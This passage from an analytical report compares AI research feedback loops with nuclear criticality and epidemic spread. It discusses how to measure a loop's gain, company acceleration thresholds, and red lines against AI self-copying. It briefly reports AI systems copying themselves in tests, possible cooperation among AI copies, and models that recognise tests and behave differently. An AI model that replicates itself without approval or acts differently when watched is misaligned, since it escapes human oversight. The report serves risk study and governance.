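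The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe can end sooner, with plenty of possible improvements left.

### What growth to infinity would take

When r is above one, the simple equation implies that the research loop reaches infinity by a fixed date. If the loop could do this even approximately, the threshold would be about as sharp as possible. This is very unlikely, because Ord found that it requires generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero.

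If each trip around the feedback loop takes six months and squares the software's efficiency, an efficiency of 2 grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

A feedback loop can complete infinitely many trips in a finite time only if the trips get shorter quickly enough. If they take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, all of them together take 24 months. If they instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the nth trip taking 12/n months, the total grows without limit. The first hundred trips take about five years and the first million about fourteen.

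If the generation times shrink quickly enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding the same amount on every trip is enough, because infinitely many equal amounts have no finite total. Ord proves that the two conditions are independent, so no improvement per trip, however large, can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Ord mentions an early example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers double in speed every two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers do the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But a factory needs some minimum time to make a faster chip, and Ord thinks every kind of loop has a minimum time like this.

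If trips around the loop have a minimum duration, the acceleration ends in steady growth at a higher rate. Suppose each trip raises the software's efficiency by 20 percent, the first takes six months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter. At the start, efficiency rises 1.44-fold in a year. If no trip can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after about four years, and efficiency then rises about ninefold a year until it reaches some other limit. Ord expects a similar sequence, in which growth at human speed is followed by acceleration, then constant growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

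On this account, even a loop that crosses the threshold and stays above it would accelerate only for a time. Its growth would stay finite, but that would be little comfort to anyone who lived through the four years.

### Speed without a gain above one

Progress can also become dangerously fast while the loop's gain stays below one. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post that appears to be machine-written, reports a calculation from the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. In that calculation, with r at 0.7, the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years' worth of progress even if computing power stops growing.

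The blog is a weak source, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Forethought's median guess is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. If efficiency normally triples every year and, as in Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, an eightfold speedup would produce about 3.3 years of ordinary progress in the first year. By the end of that year, the pace would fall to about 1.7 times normal, and the second year would bring only 1.2 years of progress. Most of the danger in this case would come in the first few months.

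The jump may be smaller and more gradual than this. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares AI that can do half of the research tasks to doubling the research staff, and AI that can do 90 percent to a tenfold increase. So by the time AI could do all the tasks, earlier systems would already have sped up research a good deal and found many of the easier improvements.

Researchers disagree about how strong the loop is now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Naam argued that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a gain of 0.1 to 0.2. A gain that low would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

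METR's later estimate for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a loop that weak. Lorica reports that METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Their lowest estimate, a 1.1-fold acceleration, would fit Naam's figures, but their central estimate of 1.9-fold would not.

A 1.9-fold acceleration doesn't mean that the loop's gain has passed one, either. A steady gain of about 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress and then hold it there. So far, the acceleration fits both a loop that compounds and one that levels off. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,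 agrees with many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He stresses that it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Ord gives a simple example of how AI progress could be dangerous without crossing the threshold. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, with a feedback gain that never comes near one, and nothing else about the curve changes. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Work on safety might not speed up as much, and people would have little time to learn from the mistakes of one generation of models before the next arrived. A laboratory three months behind the leader would be two and a half years behind at the old rate.

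## Can the gain be measured before it passes one?

Enrico Fermi's team measured the progress of the first nuclear reactor as they built it, and predicted when its gain would reach one. The reactor was a heap of graphite blocks at the University of Chicago, with lumps of uranium in every second layer. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactors, dates the start of construction to 16 November 1942. By late November, Fermi knew that the gain, called the multiplication factor or k, would reach one when the crew finished the 56th layer. They added a 57th layer, which had no uranium, on the night of 1 December, and the reactor ran the next afternoon.

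### Why Fermi's plot fell to zero

The neutron count in a subcritical reactor settles at the supply of stray neutrons divided by (1 − k), as in the earlier examples. In Chicago, the stray neutrons came from cosmic rays and from uranium nuclei that split by themselves. A curve of the count is hard to extrapolate because it rises gently until shortly before it shoots up. The inverse of the count is much easier:

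1/count = (1 − k)/supply.

As long as the supply is steady, the inverse count reaches zero exactly when k reaches one. Take an imaginary reactor with a supply of 100 neutrons per generation, in which every ten layers add 0.1 to k:

| Layers | k | Neutron count | 100 divided by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 250 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 333 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.2 |
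| 50 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last column falls by 0.1 every ten layers, so by layer 30 the builders can already tell that it will reach zero at layer 60, even without knowing k. This would be hard to predict from the first three counts alone.

In practice, Fermi plotted the inverse count multiplied by the square of the pile's effective radius, because a detector at the centre of a bigger pile counts more neutrons even if the material produces only as many as it absorbs. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, also includes a graph of the raw counts, which it calls "less useful but more direct and dramatic".

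The team could take these measurements safely because they kept rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, locked in the pile during construction. Any one rod was enough to stop the reaction from sustaining itself. Once a day, the team took the rods out, measured the neutrons and put the rods back.

Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* that the count tracks the amplification only if the neutron supply and the detector's efficiency and position stay the same. If the supply had doubled between two of Fermi's measurements, the inverse count would have halved, and the pile would have seemed much closer to critical than it was.

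The plot also predicts the threshold poorly from measurements far below it. Hutchinson and colleagues reanalysed experiments at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, when physicists measured increasingly large uranium spheres as material arrived. The largest weighed about 15 kilograms, while pure uranium-235 needs 46 kilograms to sustain a reaction without a surrounding reflector. Predictions of the critical mass from the smallest spheres varied widely, and those from larger spheres came closer to the modern value. Even today, measurements far below the threshold are often very uncertain.

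Measuring close to the threshold is more accurate but more dangerous. In August 1945, the Los Alamos physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a brick of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, onto a plutonium core that was almost critical. He died of radiation poisoning less than a month later.

### Counting outbreaks that died out

Epidemiologists can estimate R without tracing who infected whom. If R is below one, the average outbreak has 1/(1 − R) cases, so the average size gives R:

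R = 1 − (number of outbreaks/total number of cases).

Suppose travellers bring measles into a country 40 times in a year, and the country records 100 cases, including the travellers. The average outbreak has 2.5 cases, so R is 0.6. This method works well for a disease that can no longer sustain its own spread because of vaccination but keeps arriving from abroad.

The estimate is sensitive to missed outbreaks. If doctors overlook 20 travellers who infected nobody, they see only 20 outbreaks and 80 cases, and R appears to be 0.75. Missing cases within the outbreaks they do notice makes R appear too low.

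A less obvious problem is that outbreaks that died out look much the same whether R is below or above one. In the earlier model of AI copies, where each copy starts successors and disappears at constant rates, outbreaks that die out have the same distribution of sizes when R is 1.25 as when R is 0.8, with an average of five copies. The distributions also match for any other R and 1/R.

The two cases differ only in how many outbreaks never end. At an R of 0.8, all of them die out, but at 1.25, one in five keeps growing. If 20 separate outbreaks have all died out, an R of 1.25 is unlikely, because at that R all 20 would die out only about 1 percent of the time. An R of 1.05 is much harder to exclude, because 95 percent of its outbreaks die out. The probability of seeing every outbreak die out at that R falls below 5 percent only with 62 or more outbreaks.

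The formula from the measles example, in which R equals the share of cases that did not come from abroad, does not work for AI research. Applied to the 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, it would give a gain of 0.26. But if Claude stopped improving tomorrow, it could go on leading that share for years without progress getting any faster.

### Small errors near one

Suppose a careful study estimates a loop's gain at 0.90, give or take 0.05. The amplification factor is 10 at the central estimate, but 6.7 at a gain of 0.85 and 20 at 0.95. An error of about 6 percent in the gain can therefore double the predicted effect.

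Climate scientists have the same problem. Warming adds water vapour to the air and melts ice, and both cause more warming. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that this feedback explains why estimates of future warming have a long upper tail. Without feedback, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees. With a gain of 0.65, the warming is 3.4 degrees. If the gain is uncertain by 0.13 in either direction, the warming could be anywhere from 2.5 to 5.5 degrees, so the range extends more than twice as far above the central estimate as below it.

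The same arithmetic can be used to work out the gain from an observed amplification. If a loop amplifies its input between 7 and 13 times, its gain is between 0.86 and 0.92. Fermi measured the total effect of the loop, so a large error in the count became a small error in the gain. Estimates for AI research mostly take the harder approach of multiplying uncertain parts together.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before comes closer to Fermi's approach. If the whole speed-up came from feedback and the loop had already settled, the gain would be 1 − 1/1.9, or 0.47, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would give gains of 0.33 to 0.64.

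This formula always gives an answer below one, because it assumes that the amplification has stopped rising. A loop with a gain of 1.1 amplifies its input 2.1 times after one trip, and the formula then gives 0.52. After two trips the amplification is 3.31, and the formula gives 0.70.

Fermi could check that assumption by waiting for the neutron count to settle, which takes less than a minute when k is 0.9. A research loop with the same gain and a six-month cycle would take 22 years to come within one percent of its final level.

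Repeated measurements could reveal the gain sooner, because dividing each rise in amplification by the previous one gives the gain. At a gain of 0.9, the amplification rises by 0.9 on the first trip around the loop and 0.81 on the second, whereas at 1.1 it rises by 1.1 and then 1.21. But the interval around METR's estimate is 1.3 wide, which is more than the second rise in either case. The outside inputs would also have to stay constant, but AI companies keep adding staff and computing power.

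### Slow recovery as a warning

The closer a loop's gain is to one from below, the more slowly the loop recovers from a shock. At a gain of 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven trips around the loop to halve, and at 0.99 it takes 69. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) proposed slow recovery as a general warning that a system, such as a lake, a climate or a financial market, may be close to a tipping point. Ordinary fluctuations also last longer and grow larger as the threshold approaches, so nobody has to shock the system on purpose to look for the warning.

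In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. Among those that collapsed, the usual warning signs of a tipping point appeared too often. Researchers who search the records of past collapses for these signs can therefore find them even where they mean nothing. In another paper that year, Boettiger and Hastings found that common warning signs often miss real transitions or raise false alarms, even under favourable assumptions.

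AI research also goes around the loop too few times for a precise estimate. Under the standard formula for the error in such estimates, measuring a gain of 0.9 to within 0.05 takes about 76 trips, or 38 years at six months each. Short records also tend to make fluctuations look less persistent than they are, which would make the loop seem further from the threshold.

The gain would also have to stay nearly constant while the loop recovered from a shock. A company that releases a new model every few months probably changes the gain several times before the effect of a shock has halved.

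### What would settle the gain of each AI loop?

| Loop | Quantity to measure | Data that exist | Experiment that would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies | Successors per copy before removal | Success rates for copying on test networks | Launch copies at a steady rate on a closed network and slow down their removal in steps | A test network differs from the internet, and large groups of copies may cooperate |
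| AI research (return to research) | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Past growth of efficiency, staff and chips | Give teams random amounts of labour and computing, then test their discoveries at several scales | Few companies can afford the largest scale |
| AI research (pass-through) | Rise in research effort per one percent rise in efficiency | Staff surveys and benchmark scores | Give researchers older or newer models at random | It takes thousands of tasks, and faster tasks may not mean faster research |
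| AI revenue | Dollars available for computing per dollar spent on it | Anthropic's accounts and press reports about OpenAI | Give a new model to randomly chosen customers first, and compare what they spend | Revenue arrives late, and some customers spend investors' money |

Fermi's method would transfer best to AI copies. Suppose that testers launch 100 copies a month on a closed network, and each copy starts 0.4 successors a month. The testers remove copies at a chosen rate, and the population settles when launches and successors together equal removals:

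1/population = (removal rate − 0.4)/100.

If copies last two weeks on average, the removal rate is 2 a month and the population settles at about 63. At a removal rate of 1 a month, it settles at 167. The inverse population falls from 0.016 to 0.006. If it keeps falling in a straight line as the removal rate drops, it will reach zero at 0.4 a month, when copies last two and a half months on average. The testers can therefore predict how quickly defenders have to remove copies to keep the population from sustaining itself, although R was never above 0.4 in their tests.

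A test like this would need models that can copy themselves and defenders who remove the copies at a known rate. It would miss the danger of cooperation if the copies only begin to help one another in groups of several hundred. The line would then bend towards zero earlier than the first measurements suggested.

The revenue loop's gain can be calculated directly from a company's accounts, but predicting it is harder. Anthropic's gain rose above one and fell back within three quarters, mostly for reasons that had little to do with how capable its models were.

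To measure how far revenue helps AI progress accelerate, researchers would need to know how much more money a better model brings in. A company could help them estimate this by giving the new model to randomly chosen customers first, although some of the other customers might leave for a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know how a company's cost of raising money from investors changes when its models improve, since investors still pay for much of the computing.

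### What trials could show about research

The simplest trial is to give AI to some researchers and not others. In a similar trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with it, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys.

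*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader comparison of people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. If AI working alone does best, it could probably automate more of the research. If people working with AI do best, people still add something, though what they add depends on how the two divide the work. These trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and results from different years may not be comparable because people vary more than models do.

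The gain depends on how much faster researchers become with the next, slightly better model. A trial that withholds AI completely from some researchers doesn't measure this, even if it finds that AI makes the others twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. Such a trial could randomly assign researchers either an older or a newer model.

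A trial comparing two models one point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to be large. If r is one, the loop accelerates by itself when a point adds 15 percent to research effort, and the rough estimate so far is 9 percent. If about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical time, telling 15 percent from 9 percent would require around 2,800 tasks in each group. With models four points apart, about 170 tasks per group would be enough, but the result would be an average over the four points, and the latest point may matter more than the earlier ones.

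Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast people do tasks, and research as a whole may speed up by much less. Researchers who depend on the newest model might also refuse to take part, or keep their hardest problems out of the trial.

Trials could also show how far computing power limits research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

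Suppose that doubling both labour and computing would double progress. If managers say that doubling either one alone would increase progress by about 40 percent, the two can replace each other moderately well. An answer of only 5 percent would mean that more of one is almost useless without more of the other. But these answers are opinions, and managers have never worked with a million AI researchers.

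Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed similar experiments, including one that would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and record how many useful ideas they find. They would also test whether ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of the progress in AI software comes from better data. They concede that experiments alone won't settle the debate, because the largest training runs are too expensive for nearly everyone and researchers could still interpret good data with the wrong model.

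### Numbers that companies could publish

AI companies already have some of the missing information. The most useful number may be the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI models to do research.

A company that spends well divides its budget among researchers, experiments and AI so that an extra dollar buys the same amount of research in each. An input's share of the budget, as a fraction, then equals the percentage by which research rises when the company buys one percent more of that input. If running AI takes 20 percent of the budget, one percent more AI labour adds about 0.2 percent to research effort.

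Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older estimates of how far better models can replace more computing. On those estimates, one more point on the Epoch index is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. At a budget share of 20 percent, that adds only 3 to 6 percent to research effort. With r at one, the gain would be between 0.2 and 0.4, and it would reach one only if the share rose to at least half of the budget.

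The share of its research budget that Anthropic spends on running AI is a check on the earlier estimate of 0.56, which assumed that Claude makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive. That share would have to be between 29 and 57 percent to match the estimate. If Anthropic disclosed a share of 5 percent, the fourfold figure would look much too high.

The check is rough because the estimates of how models replace computing are out of date and come from two studies that used different tasks. A company whose use of AI is growing rapidly also may not have found the best way to divide its budget, in which case the share reflects only how useful the company believes AI is.

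Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on the training compute of models released since 2024, spending on experiments, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. These data would improve estimates of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a note for METR, two of them call their calculation "very loose" and say that the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part.

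The formula for r assumes steady progress, so it would stop working just when people most needed it. If AI suddenly doubled the growth rate of research effort, efficiency would at first improve no faster than before, because the amount of effort would have barely changed. The measured r would fall by half, even though research had not become harder. Someone who multiplied the pass-through by this r could conclude that the loop was weakening when it was strengthening. Measuring r when progress is not steady is still an open problem.

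Several of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose would also help. They include the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance, the number of AI researchers, and how companies divide computing among uses. Other measures track how well people oversee AI research, for example by counting the faulty results that get past reviewers.

Companies have reasons to keep much of this secret. Chan and colleagues point out that if trials showed people with AI doing much better than AI alone, the results could undermine a company's marketing of its agents, while if AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

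### What Fermi had that AI researchers lack

Fermi's neutrons went through a huge number of generations every day, so he could measure one layer properly before the crew added the next. A research loop that takes six months per cycle has completed only about a dozen cycles in the past six years. Burtsev argues that researchers would need several development cycles to estimate how strong the feedback is and how fast research is getting harder. Four cycles would take two years, and the gain could pass one in that time.

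The gain of Fermi's pile also changed only when somebody added a layer or moved a rod, but the gain of an AI research loop can change without anyone intending it. This can happen when staff learn to use an existing model better, a rival publishes a useful method, or a manager drops a slow review step. Researchers then have to guess how much the gain has changed.

Fermi's detectors were also simple and independent of the pile. AI models, unlike neutrons, increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, as Chan and colleagues note. Fermi's detectors kept working as the counts rose, whereas AI models soon become too capable for the tests to measure. AI companies also own much of the data on AI research.

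One part of the Chicago work might still be worth imitating. Before building the full reactor, Fermi's group built a long series of small "exponential piles", which leaked too many neutrons to sustain a reaction. By measuring how neutrons spread through them, the group could calculate what k would be in a pile so large that leakage didn't matter. Reed gives this value as 1.039 for one of the small piles, so a large enough pile of the same materials would sustain a reaction.

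An AI company could similarly run a small research loop on a fixed set of chips. AI agents would improve the training of a small model, and the improved model would help with the next round. Each round might take days. After a few dozen rounds, the company could see whether improvements were arriving faster or slower, without growth in staff or computing affecting the result.

Fermi could use theory to predict how a large pile would behave from measurements on small ones, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. A loop run with small models could understate the gain of the full-size loop, because small models may be too weak to help with research at all. It could also overstate the gain, because small experiments need little compute, while a single useful test at full size may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

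## How do these thresholds compare with conventional cutoffs?

No law uses a gain of one as a limit, because nobody can yet measure the gain well enough to enforce it. Legislators have instead relied on quantities that companies can count, mainly computing operations and revenue.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, the Commission explained that it would cover the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Commission can change the threshold without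 a new law but has not done so.

American policymakers chose a figure ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law passed later that year. California's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature first combined 10^26 operations with $100 million of spending on computing, then replaced the spending test with California's revenue limit. Illinois also uses limits on computing and revenue.

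### What the companies watch for

The companies' own thresholds are closer to the research loop. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, defined as two years of progress at the average pace from 2018 to 2024 in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the second threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

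Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The factor of two remains, but the baseline is now the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which quotes the company's filings, describes a further condition, that the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

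The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a lower threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher threshold is met if a model is a better research scientist than any human, or if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind watches for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and for one that could replace any Google team working on AI algorithms at a similar cost.

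A threshold at a twofold or fivefold speed-up is as much a convention as one at 10^25 operations of training compute, because a research loop doesn't change in kind between 1.8 times and twice its old speed. But unlike training compute, the speed-up rises as the loop gets stronger.

### Red lines against copying and self-improvement

Some proposals name the loops directly. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. It rules out any AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs, so they combined this red line with a compute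 threshold.

At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists added that developers should have to show their governments that their systems won't cross such lines, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Their fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists loss of control among the challenges further ahead.

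In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The text does not mention copying or self-improvement. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, gives the example of a ban on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but the organisers do not endorse any particular line. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists "No self-replication" as a possible red line, but warns that some lines on its list may lack the properties a good red line needs.

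None of these texts mentions a gain of one. The line against copying is at zero, since a single unapproved copy would cross it, even if that copy never made another. Zero is as distinctive as one and much easier to explain. It also leaves a wide margin, because a system can copy itself occasionally while its reproduction number stays far below one.

On a strict reading, AI systems may have already crossed this line. IDAIS's wording covers any system able to copy itself, as some did in Pan and colleagues' tests. The experimenters had asked them to try, so whether they crossed the line depends on whether a request counts as approval. No known population of AI copies sustains itself outside a laboratory.

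Self-improvement has no such zero point, because AI already does part of AI research. A ban on all AI contributions to that research would have stopped the industry years ago, so the Global Call's example includes the word "significantly". Someone then has to decide how much improvement is significant, which is the same problem as choosing between 10^25 and 10^26.

### Five tests

A useful threshold should be observable by developers, verifiable by rivals and hard to evade. It should also mark a real change and give some warning.

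| Test | 10^25 operations | Twofold acceleration | Research gain of one | No unapproved copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer observe it? | Yes | Roughly, and late | Not yet | If it notices the copy |
| Can rivals verify it? | In part | Only with inside access | Only with inside access | Rarely |
| Does it mark a real change? | No | No | Yes, in the long run | Yes, from none to some |
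| Can a developer game it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give warning? | Yes, of size | Little | Yes, if someone can measure the approach | Little |

The dispute over Anthropic's speed in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below twofold, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold mark by mid-July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Researchers would find it even harder to agree on the gain of a feedback loop.

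The revenue loop's gain is easier to observe, but Anthropic's crossed one in both directions in 2026 without any obvious effect on safety.

Every option is hard to verify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Still, inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that large training runs need. To verify a gain, a rival would need to know how productive a company's researchers are and what its next models can do. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public report because they could help other developers. Verifying a gain therefore requires trusted inspectors inside the company, while verifying a compute limit requires them mainly at data centres.

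Compute limits do worst on the third test because the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023 using about 4 × 10^23. If it falls tenfold a year, 10^22 would be enough. A regulator who wants to catch dangerous abilities therefore has a reason to lower the limit every year. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a regulator who wants to catch only the leading companies has a reason to raise it.

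A compute limit is also a poor indicator of the loop's gain, though it could be useful as a brake. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of chips can delay the most capable systems without changing whether improvements compound. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI. If companies have eight times the computing they need when AGI arrives, the shortage never slows them, but if they have only twice as much, they have to wait for more data centres before they can run a superintelligence.

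Developers can get around each of these lines. Training a small model on a large one's answers gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. A well-funded laboratory with no products falls outside California's heaviest duties, however strong its research loop is. A company judged on acceleration has an incentive to choose a fast baseline, and one judged on its gain could choose a low value for the return to research. A rule that requires human approval is weak if an employee can approve a thousand changes with one click.

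Compute gives the earliest warning, since a company knows how large a training run will be before it starts. Measures of acceleration come late, because researchers finish the work that speeds up progress months before the resulting models are tested. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Its policy deals with the delay by letting the company count a doubling that it only expects. That gives earlier warning, but outsiders can't check the decision without the withheld forecasts.

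### Is a line with a reason easier to hold?

The strongest argument for conventional cutoffs is that people can see them, as Schelling's theory requires. Two governments might sincerely promise to stay below a gain of one but still disagree for years about whether either had kept the promise.

Drink-driving laws followed this path. Early American laws banned driving while "intoxicated", which sounds like a change in kind, and left courts to decide who was. Later laws set limits on blood alcohol. In a large American study, drivers with 0.05 percent were about 1.4 times as likely to crash as sober drivers, those with 0.08 percent 2.7 times, and those with 0.10 percent 4.8 times. No point on this scale stands out, but the 0.08 percent limit works well enough because police can test a driver's breath in minutes.

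The blood alcohol limit for drivers has also become stricter. American experts first proposed 0.15 percent in the 1930s. Most states later used 0.10 and then 0.08, and Utah now uses 0.05. So people can tighten an arbitrary limit rather than gradually loosen it, if the evidence improves and someone who benefits from a stricter limit can argue for it.

The exact position of a drink-driving limit doesn't matter much, because a driver slightly over it is only slightly more dangerous than one slightly under it. But two AI research loops on either side of a gain of one can have very different outcomes. Misplacing a threshold is therefore a more serious mistake in AI, and a reason for choosing a particular threshold is more valuable.

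A threshold is also easier to defend against requests for a slightly higher limit if there is a reason for it. A company that wants a limit of 2 × 10^25 operations can fairly ask what is special about 10^25, and the only answer is that legislators had to choose some number. If the company wants to run AI copies with a reproduction number of 1.1, officials can reply that the copies would multiply without anyone launching them.

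The reply is weaker for the research loop. A manager whose loop had reached a gain of 1.02 could truthfully say that another month would make almost no difference, and say the same a month later. Here a gain of one explains why the line is where it is, but it doesn't make a small overshoot harmful. Companies could also argue about which loops to count instead of about the number.

Having a reason for a threshold doesn't guarantee that the response to crossing it will stay the same. In criticisms included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, though the acceleration threshold kept its factor of two. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications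 and would publish further reports. The policy's plans for that situation include detailed records of critical AI development and a search for threats from both employees and AI systems.

China and the United States may both worry about AI progress that feeds on itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, China's main standards body for AI, as saying that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. If so, the shared concern could give negotiators a reason to set a limit, even if the limit has to be defined by something they can count.

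### A trigger below one

Governments could combine the two kinds of threshold by choosing something countable and setting the limit well before the point where the feedback loop's gain is likely to reach one.

In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects between 12 and 18 others. To bring that number, R, below one, more than 1 − 1/12 of the population, or about 92 percent, must be immune if R starts at 12, and about 94 percent if it starts at 18. Health authorities count vaccinations because they can't observe R directly, and the World Health Organization's target is 95 percent coverage with two doses. Two doses fail to protect about 3 percent of people, so 95 percent coverage makes only about 92 percent immune. R is then 0.94 at the low end and 1.4 at the high end, which means the target has a sound basis but leaves a thin margin at best.

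For AI research, the margin has to allow for error and delay. The rough estimate of the gain, 0.56, assumed a return to research of one. If the return is really 2.1, as Ho's best guess about software progress implies, the true gain is 2.1 times the estimate. To be safe, a company would then have to act when its estimate reached 1/2.1, or 0.48. Davidson and Houlden think the return could be three times their central guess, and an error that large would lower the trigger to 0.33.

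Acting also takes time. Suppose the true gain rises by 0.2 a year, and a company needs six months to notice, check the evidence and slow down. It then has to start when the true gain could be as high as 0.9:

| Possible error in the estimate | Trigger with no delay | Trigger with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| True gain up to 1.3 times the estimate | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Up to 2.1 times | 0.48 | 0.43 |
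| Up to 3 times | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With an error of 2.1 or 3 times, the estimate of 0.56 is already past the trigger. The lower estimate of 0.28, from Anthropic's August report, is just short of the strictest trigger. If companies also learn from one another, each company's trigger must be even lower.

If the estimate is right, a company that stopped at 0.43 would be stopping a loop that makes progress only about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and it would give up whatever benefits faster research would have brought. Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. The margins in the table put that burden on the developer, as IDAIS proposed in Venice. If regulators had to prove that the gain was above one before acting, the same uncertainty would push the trigger above one.

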